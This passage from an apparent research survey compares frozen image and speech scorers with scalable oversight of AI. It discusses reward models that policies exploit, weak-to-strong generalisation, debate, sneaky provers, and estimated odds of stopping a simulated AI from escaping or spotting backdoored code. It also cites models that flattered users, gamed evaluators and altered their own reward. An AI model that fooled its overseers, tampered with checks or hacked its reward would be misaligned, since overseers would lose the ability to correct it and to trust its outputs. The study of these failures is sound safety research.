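Kim and Sim trained on HPS and judged mainly with PickScore and ImageReward. They say this evaluation is meaningful only if the scorers' weaknesses differ. Their human study had 17 participants, which they consider too few for firm conclusions. The main tests of R2M also relied on model judges, in this case language models.

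Human checks are stronger, but they measure only what raters are asked to judge. A rater who sees two pictures at a time can't notice that a thousand others share the same face. The comparison with Flow-GRPO shows which trained generator people prefer, but even that one could be worse than the original model. *Z-Reward* (2026), which presents a scorer that learns from written reasoning, reports blind human comparisons on 400 prompts that confirmed the gains in its own score. Arena's public votes are the largest test of this kind, but its preference scorer learned from votes on the same site, so the result may partly reflect that audience's taste.

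A test of a remedy is harder when researchers know the flaw in advance, as they did in the sunset and wrong-drawer experiments. Researchers could test GARDO in a similar way by planting a flaw that the proxy, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward all reward, then counting how often it appears before and after training.

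## What the cases imply for scalable oversight

People can check most of what image and speech generators produce. They can count the cats in a picture, see extra fingers and hear flat intonation, so researchers can find out when a frozen scorer has rewarded a policy for bad output. Scalable oversight concerns work that people can't reliably check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human reviewers could not tell with confidence whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run, yet their approval might be the only training signal available.

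Researchers therefore study the problem on tasks where someone knows the right answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) describes a design called sandwiching, in which a weaker group of people uses a model to try to match a stronger group, and the model's ability lies between the two. Experiments with frozen scorers have a similar structure, because the scorer supervises the policy and human raters can later identify the scorer's mistakes.

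### Helpers that a policy can fool

The pessimistic argument appears in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI. Most plans for aligning an advanced AI system (the main system) rely on helper models that score it, train it or inspect it. FAR.AI's researchers believe that every current model doing a non-trivial task has inputs that fool it. When training rewards the main system for a helper's approval, fooling the helper is one way to earn the reward. The risk depends on the main system's ability to exploit the helper and its incentive to do so. The essay offers these ratings, which are openly subjective:

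| Role of the helper | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model in reinforcement learning | Medium | High | High |
| Judge in an oversight method such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Source of examples to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Auditor that inspects the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Experiments with the board game Go suggest that highly capable models aren't hard to fool, which makes this matter more. Researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. They used less than 14 percent of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo, and the opponent won 97 percent of its games. A later version won 76 percent even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, far more than it needs for superhuman play.

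The robot experiments by Luo and colleagues also support the argument, because a small policy exploited a much larger scorer through ordinary training updates.

Probably the best reply to the FAR.AI essay came from a reader in the discussion below it, who argued that developers who train on human feedback can keep collecting judgments as the policy changes. When the policy finds an exploit, people see the outputs and mark them down, and the reward model learns from the correction, so it only has to be accurate about the policy's current outputs. A fragile reward model needs more human judgments, but it doesn't ruin the policy as long as the exploits don't fool people too. The reader also expected the number of judgments needed to fall, because larger models learn from fewer examples.

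A defender of the essay answered that the number of judgments needed could grow enormously if people had to correct most exploits one at a time. Adversarial training, which corrects a model on deliberately misleading examples, has made models more robust, but they remain open to attack. Human judgments might also arrive too slowly when training has to teach abilities that people don't have.

The perception cases can't show whether correcting a scorer would prevent exploitation, because a frozen scorer by definition receives no corrections. Where researchers did bring in new judgments, the results suggest that doing so helps. Human comparisons, for example, avoided the monotone speech that Shin and colleagues got from a fixed recogniser. But listeners can hear monotone speech at once, and correction depends on people recognising the exploit.

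The two sides also disagreed about whether hacking a reward model is dangerous or merely wasteful. The reader expected that a policy that games its reward model would do somewhat worse work, which developers would have commercial reasons to fix. The defender worried that rewarding bad behaviour even temporarily could create a tendency in the policy that later corrections would only teach it to hide. Oversaturated portraits and oversized signs fit the reader's view, but they are poor evidence against the defender's, since an image generator has little opportunity to hide a tendency from people who can see its pictures.

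To reduce that risk, FAR.AI's researchers suggest returning the main system to an earlier checkpoint after people correct the overseer, then training it again so that it keeps nothing it learned from the exploit. The overseer then only has to avoid being exploited the same way twice. GARDO does the opposite when it moves its reference model forward. Image generators would be an easy place to test the rollback method, because people could count how often a known flaw returned.

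### Learning more than the supervisor knows

The optimistic argument is that a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor without adopting all its mistakes. To test this, Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a larger model, the student, on those imperfect labels. To measure how well the student could have done, they trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels and called its performance the strong ceiling. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the student outperforms its supervisor.

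The standard measure is *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

One of the experiments used a fixed perception model as the supervisor. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, correctly labels 56.6 percent of the pictures in a standard test. Burns and colleagues used its labels to train a simple classifier on top of DINO, a stronger vision model that had been trained without class labels. This classifier reached 64.2 percent accuracy, which is higher than AlexNet's but lower than the 74.9 percent reached with correct labels. It therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the classifier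 trained on correct labels, a PGR of about 0.42.

The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family:

- On 22 datasets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. The team then added a training term that reinforces the student's own confident answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.
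- On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40 percent when the student was only slightly stronger. Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped.
- On predicting which ChatGPT answer people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent. First training the student to predict the text of the answers, without the preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 points.

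The weak result on preferences matters most here, because developers would take the reward from a model that predicts preferences. Burns and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

The kind of mistake the supervisor makes also matters. When the researchers replaced the supervisor's mistakes with random ones at the same accuracy, students could do much better than their labels, because they had no pattern to copy. When the researchers instead made the supervisor trivial to imitate by writing its answer into each question, PGR fell from around 20 percent to almost zero, and from around 80 to about 5 percent with the confidence term. A superhuman model that can predict human judgments well might likewise copy human mistakes.

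The planted preference for sunsets was a consistent bias, and it did far more damage than random mistakes in the critiques. The known biases of scorers such as HPS are also consistent, so a student trained on their labels would probably learn them.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether such gains carry over to new data. They paired supervisors of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with students of 8 billion. They trained each pair on one preference dataset, then tested both models on other datasets about the same broad quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. One Llama student beat its supervisor by 1.7 points on the kind of data it had trained on, and by 5.8 and 0.6 points on two unfamiliar datasets. A Qwen student trained on another dataset did 3.1 points worse than its supervisor even on familiar data.

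On unfamiliar datasets, students trained in the ordinary way scored an average of 6.37 points below the ceiling, and Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of those points to weak supervision. Most of the shortfall would have remained with correct labels, so better supervision on one dataset isn't enough to make a reward model reliable on another.

Their results also show that PGR can be misleading. One student had a PGR of 1,537.5 percent because its supervisor was less than a tenth of a point below the ceiling, so even a small gain produced a very large percentage.

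The team's remedy, ANCHOR, resembles a KL penalty but acts on the student's internal representations. It penalises the student when its representation of an answer moves away from the untrained copy's. ANCHOR cut the part of the shortfall due to weak labels to 0.23 points, though one student still did worse than its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset.

### Labels given once and scores given repeatedly

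Weak-to-strong generalisation doesn't refute the pessimistic argument, because the supervisor labels a fixed set of examples before the student trains on them, so the student can't search for the supervisor's mistakes. A mistake that the supervisor makes once in 10,000 examples affects about one label in 10,000, and the student can't improve its training score by making the situations that cause the mistake more common.

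In reinforcement learning, the policy's own outputs determine what the scorer sees, so under a weak KL penalty even a one-in-10,000 mistake can come to dominate those outputs. AlexNet's labels helped DINO surpass AlexNet, but if an image generator earned a reward whenever AlexNet recognised a cat, training would favour any picture that AlexNet mistakes for a cat. FAR.AI's ratings reflect this difference by treating imitation as less risky than a reward model.

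Burns and colleagues did not train any policy against their reward models, and they list robustness to such training as an open question. Le and colleagues tested selecting the best of four answers, a much weaker form of optimisation than training a policy. A good PGR would therefore mean that developers had a better scorer, but they would still have to find out how long a policy could train against it.

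Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, report a success that does involve repeated scoring. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning and compared it with its earlier self. Their reward for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$\Delta(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$$

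An answer's log-probability under the small model after training, minus its log-probability before training, is positive when training made the answer more likely. This difference equals the reward that trained the small model, apart from a scaling factor and a constant for each question, by the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. A larger model can then train on the difference as its reward, with its own KL penalty.

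Feng and colleagues' method passed on what the small model had learned without passing on its limits, even to students that were already better than the small model. On a set of competition problems, the small model scored 51.3 percent after its training, and a 7-billion-parameter student started at 56.7 percent. Imitating the small model lowered the student's score to about 50 percent, whereas training on the difference raised it to 63.1 percent.

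But the small model had learned from a program that checked answers, so the signal it passed on came from verified results, not from a weak model's judgment. The method would pass on the effects of a flawed reward just as effectively.

### Giving the judge more help

Several oversight proposals give the judge more information than a frozen scorer has. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks one, in the hope that each debater will expose the other's errors. Researchers often compare this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. It adds that in experiments with people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured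 the relevant evidence.

Kenton and colleagues compared these methods on nine tasks, using Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater or consultant and four models as judges. Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy on every task when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge answering alone is a harder baseline to beat. Most judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. When both sides had the same information, weaker judges gained little or nothing from debate, and the weakest judge did better without it. On questions about images, where the judge was as strong as the debaters, the difference between debate and answering alone was not statistically significant.

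Debate helped judges notice when a model was wrong. In one version, the model could choose which answer to defend, and it chose correctly on 71 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the type of task. Judges in consultancy tended to believe it whether it was right or wrong. In debate they caught far more of its wrong answers, though they also rejected more of its right ones. Training on consultancy verdicts would therefore be more likely than training on debate verdicts to reinforce the stronger model's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues only tested judgments on finished arguments, so the effect of training debaters to win is still unknown.

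An opposing debater could solve some of the problems seen with image scorers. For example, it could point out that one of the three cats has five legs, which a counting reward doesn't check. This would help only if the judge could confirm the claim by looking at the picture. A judge that can't tell a normal body from a deformed one would have to decide based on which debater sounded more convincing.

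Another proposal is to train the judge together with the model it judges. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) did this with school mathematics problems. A large language model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that did so. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the original prover and from all the earlier rounds, with the correct answers as labels.

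The verifiers became harder to fool with retraining. The researchers tested each one by training new provers against it for up to 8,000 steps. Until the fourth round, some provers found exploits in verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing budget. After the initial round, they found none in verifiers with a hundredth of the budget. This agrees with the finding that larger scorers tend to withstand more optimisation, and shows that retraining can add to the benefit of size.

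When the verifier was as large as the prover, however, robustness did not improve in later rounds, and the solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar verifier. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the budget made training unstable. They caution that poorly chosen settings could explain both failures.

The experiment also showed clearly that a reward can have a blind spot even if it is never wrong. When the team trained the prover only to reach correct answers, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible. Human checkers with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate. Training with the verifier kept the solutions readable but gave up some accuracy, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. It also made the helpful prover's solutions easier for people to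 judge, so a small model can sometimes stand in for a human reader. But the method needs correct answers for training, which an overseer of superhuman work would lack.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often oversight would succeed as the gap in ability grows. They set up games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat oversight, and gave models a separate Elo rating for each role. With ratings $E_G$ for the overseer and $E_H$ for the opponent, the overseer's chance of winning is

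$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A gap in general ability doesn't translate directly into a gap in these ratings, because skill at each role improves with general ability at its own rate. The team measured those rates and then estimated the chance of success when the opponent is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after a debate | 51.7% |
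| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

These estimates assume that developers choose the most favourable number of intermediate steps. At each step, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each have an 80 percent chance of success would all succeed only 51 percent of the time.

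The differences between games are more informative than the exact percentages, which deserve little trust because the games are simplified and the models date from 2025 or earlier. In debate, more capable models were better judges but not more persuasive debaters. In Backdoor Code, the attacker's rating rose faster than the overseer's, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, though the working backdoors were no harder to spot. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend choosing oversight tasks in which extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent. The experiments on policy size support similar advice, since larger policies hacked more when the exploit took skill and less when any model could manage it.

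### Overseers that make the same mistakes

Several of these proposals use one AI model to check another, which works best when the two make different mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines this in weak-to-strong generalisation, where a student with 60 percent accuracy can reach 75 percent by learning from a supervisor with 70 percent. The proposed explanation is that the models have complementary knowledge, meaning each has knowledge the other lacks, and training combines it. The researchers measured the similarity of 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks before training the students. A student that already makes the same mistakes as its supervisor has less to learn from it.

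Similarity also affects judging. Kenton and colleagues noticed that Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, and speculate that judges favour models from their own family. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of reward hacking that a policy trained by an AI judge inherits that judge's blind spots. Retraining the judge may not help, because the judge and policy can develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other.

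FAR.AI's researchers suggest using several independent helpers, so that at least one might flag a problem. They add that inputs that mislead one model often mislead others, so the helpers should use different methods. The image experiments support this advice, since similar preference scorers missed the same loss of variety.

### Where the analogy weakens

Frozen scorers represent oversight well when developers collect human judgments once, train a reward model on them and then optimise a policy against that fixed model for a long time. The fixed model keeps making the same errors and is subject to benchmark drift. The same mechanisms all occur when the scorer is CLIP or an object detector.

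The comparison is weaker for an overseer that can reason about an answer, ask questions, run tests or consult another model. CLIP cannot take a second look at a cat's legs, so its failures are a poor guide to how a human reviewer with an AI assistant would perform. But more reasoning does not guarantee better oversight. In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiments, policies usually ended up worse when the judges that trained them wrote out their reasoning.

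The analogy may also be too reassuring, because an image generator has no model of the detector that scores its pictures. Its exploits arise because the update rule reinforces whatever scored well. Wang and colleagues argue that a capable language model can learn to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, and that this habit may carry over to other tasks. The model could then behave well only when it predicts a check, or interfere with the tests and records that the overseer relies on. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which language models that had learned to flatter users went on, in some cases, to alter their own reward, a progression with no counterpart in the image or speech experiments.

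The perception experiments also differ from oversight of superhuman work in that people can grade their results. In superhuman work, a failure like the monotone speech might leave no visible sign, and Moya and colleagues proved that the training record alone can't always reveal such a failure. We therefore learn more from the perception experiments about how supervision fails than about how an overseer would notice.

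### Oversight claims that the cases support or weaken

The cases support the claim that training will find a fixed overseer's errors even if the policy is neither very capable nor deceptive. The wrong-drawer failures also showed that good average accuracy doesn't make a helper safe to optimise against.

These cases count against the claim that a weak overseer can't improve a capable model. Even the smallest scorer in the *RewardDance* trial made FLUX.1-dev better at following prompts, and Flow-GRPO's generator learned to place objects correctly. Checking an output can be easier than producing one, and a limited check can teach a useful skill if training stops in time or a penalty preserves qualities the check doesn't measure.

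A larger overseer also seems unlikely to be enough. When Ban and colleagues used a preference scorer with 27 billion parameters as the only reward, image quality still declined. A more capable overseer can better judge the qualities it is asked to assess, but many of the worst results, such as the monotone speech and the smeared pictures, came from criteria that were too narrow. Much of the discussion of scalable oversight concerns clever systems that fool their judges. These cases suggest giving equal attention to what developers ask the judge to assess, since debate or retraining will not protect a quality that nobody thought to include.

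The perception cases can't show whether people could follow a superhuman system's arguments, whether two debaters might cooperate to mislead a judge, or whether a policy would hide its aims during training. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover comes closer to these questions because it produced wrong solutions meant to convince, but the researchers instructed it to mislead and knew the correct answers.
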